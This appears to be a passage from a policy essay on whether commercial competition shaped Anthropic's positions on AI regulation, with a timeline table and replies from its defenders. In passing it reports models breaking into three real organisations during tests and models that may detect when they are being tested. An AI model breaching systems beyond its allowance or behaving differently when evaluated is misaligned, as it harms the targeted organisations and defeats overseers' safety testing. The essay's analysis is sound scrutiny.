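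Anthropic's conduct since then has been slightly better than one would expect from the table. In November, it delayed training its next frontier model by about six weeks without waiting for its rivals. It also planned to try a much shorter version of the waiting period it wanted the law to require. Six weeks is short, and a company with a strong new product on sale can delay more easily than one that is behind, but nobody forced Anthropic to do it.

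Some evidence of this pressure comes from insiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Without a comparable figure for other companies or earlier years, we can't tell whether competition has reduced that share.

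### Do Anthropic's own failures make it less believable?

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. It also paused part of its training that summer. In September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

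The breaches support Anthropic's warnings that advanced models are hard to control, because they gave it real incidents to cite. But they also weaken its claim that a safety-minded company can be trusted to build such models. An official could sensibly conclude that Anthropic is right that regulation is needed, but should have less say in what the regulation contains.

Disclosure earns some trust, because a company that reports its own failures is more believable when it reports other things. Anthropic made similar admissions in its prospectus, telling investors that its models may detect when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission weakens every reassuring test result the company gives to governments, so publishing it was not obviously self-serving. But securities law gave Anthropic good reason to disclose the problem,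 and the organisations its models had broken into might have discovered the breaches anyway.

There is little public evidence of how officials weighed the July breaches. Trump called the wider alarm that autumn "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reported, but he had been dismissive of AI risk in general, so his reaction doesn't show whether Anthropic lost his trust over the breaches. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not an official but whom Trump listens to, said that if the labs couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

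Anthropic kept its access to governments. In September, Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and dined with Trump, and the company signed the White House accord. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 that month, after UK AISI had reported that the model misbehaved in AISI's own tests. But a regulator may want to examine a model more closely because it has misbehaved, so Anthropic's continued access is not evidence that governments still trust it.

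The FTC inquiry is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's reputation for safety has not exempted it from the scrutiny its rivals face, but the inquiry covers the industry, so it doesn't show that officials trust Anthropic less than those rivals.

### What Anthropic's defenders say

One reply is that a modest law that passes protects people better than a strict bill that fails. Karnofsky makes a version of this argument about company policies, favoring those that reduce risk the most for each unit of "business pain", because measures that are very burdensome and bring little benefit can turn people against safety work in general. California's experience seems to support him, since the lighter SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. But Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the amendments Anthropic had won, and his main objection was to which models the bill covered. The reply works better for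 SB 53, which Anthropic helped defend and did not weaken.

Defenders also say that a company dropping out of the race changes nothing, because its rivals carry on. This is convincing about industry practice, since without models Anthropic could not show that a safety measure is affordable or embarrass OpenAI into copying it. But the argument is less convincing about advice to governments. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had no products to protect when they testified beside Amodei in 2023, and in some respects they asked senators for more than he did.

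A third defence is that Anthropic has taken positions that hurt it. The best-known is its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, which led the government to blacklist it. That was a real sacrifice, and Anthropic could not have known how small the financial damage would be. But the dispute was about how a customer could use its product. It shows that Anthropic will give up a contract over a principle, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would support a law that would end its lead.

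### How to tell whether the race changed a position

If competition steadily weakened Anthropic's requests, they should have become milder as it grew and caught up with its rivals. They did so only for a time:

| Date | Anthropic's position in the race | What it wanted from the law |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Generally behind OpenAI | Compulsory testing before release |
| July 2024 | Roughly level with OpenAI | Published safety plans, liability after a catastrophe, little enforcement before one |
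| June–July 2025 | Among the leaders | Transparency; "too early" for compulsory third-party checks |
| June 2026 | Ahead in hacking ability, with Mythos | Compulsory testing, outside evaluators, some power to block deployment |
| November 2026 | Among the leaders, after the release of Opus 5.5 | Power to block training as well |

Anthropic stopped asking for compulsory tests between 2023 and 2025, a retreat the critics had predicted. Amodei already knew in 2023 that the science of testing was immature, so its immaturity alone can't explain the change. Political realism might explain it, because Congress had shown little interest in regulation and the new administration was hostile to it.

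The reversal in 2026 is harder for the critics to explain. They could answer that Anthropic risks nothing by proposing strict rules while Congress is unlikely to pass them, or that a leading company benefits from slowing everyone down. Anthropic says it asked for stricter rules because its models had become much more dangerous. Those requests followed Mythos Preview, which fits Anthropic's explanation but also fits the other two.

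Stronger evidence would come from Anthropic's response to a bill that had a real chance of passing and applied equally to every leading developer, because Anthropic could not then say that it would be slowing down alone. If it opposed a requirement it had recommended for the whole industry, and had no new evidence about whether the requirement worked, commercial pressure would be the most likely explanation. Internal messages linking a change of position to a rival's release would be even stronger evidence, as would a named official's notes showing that the company had privately argued against something it publicly supported.

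The bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate may already be such a case. It reportedly stalled in October over disagreements with Anthropic. If the company wanted weaker testing, the bill is its critics' best example since SB 1047, but if it was holding out for tougher testing, they are wrong about at least this bill.

The RSP also requires Anthropic to report what it did to encourage "appropriate regulatory action" if it decides that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and justifies continuing partly by pointing to its competitors. Readers could compare Anthropic's lobbying with its warnings if the report listed specific bills and the changes it asked legislators to make, but not if it mentioned only meetings and essays.
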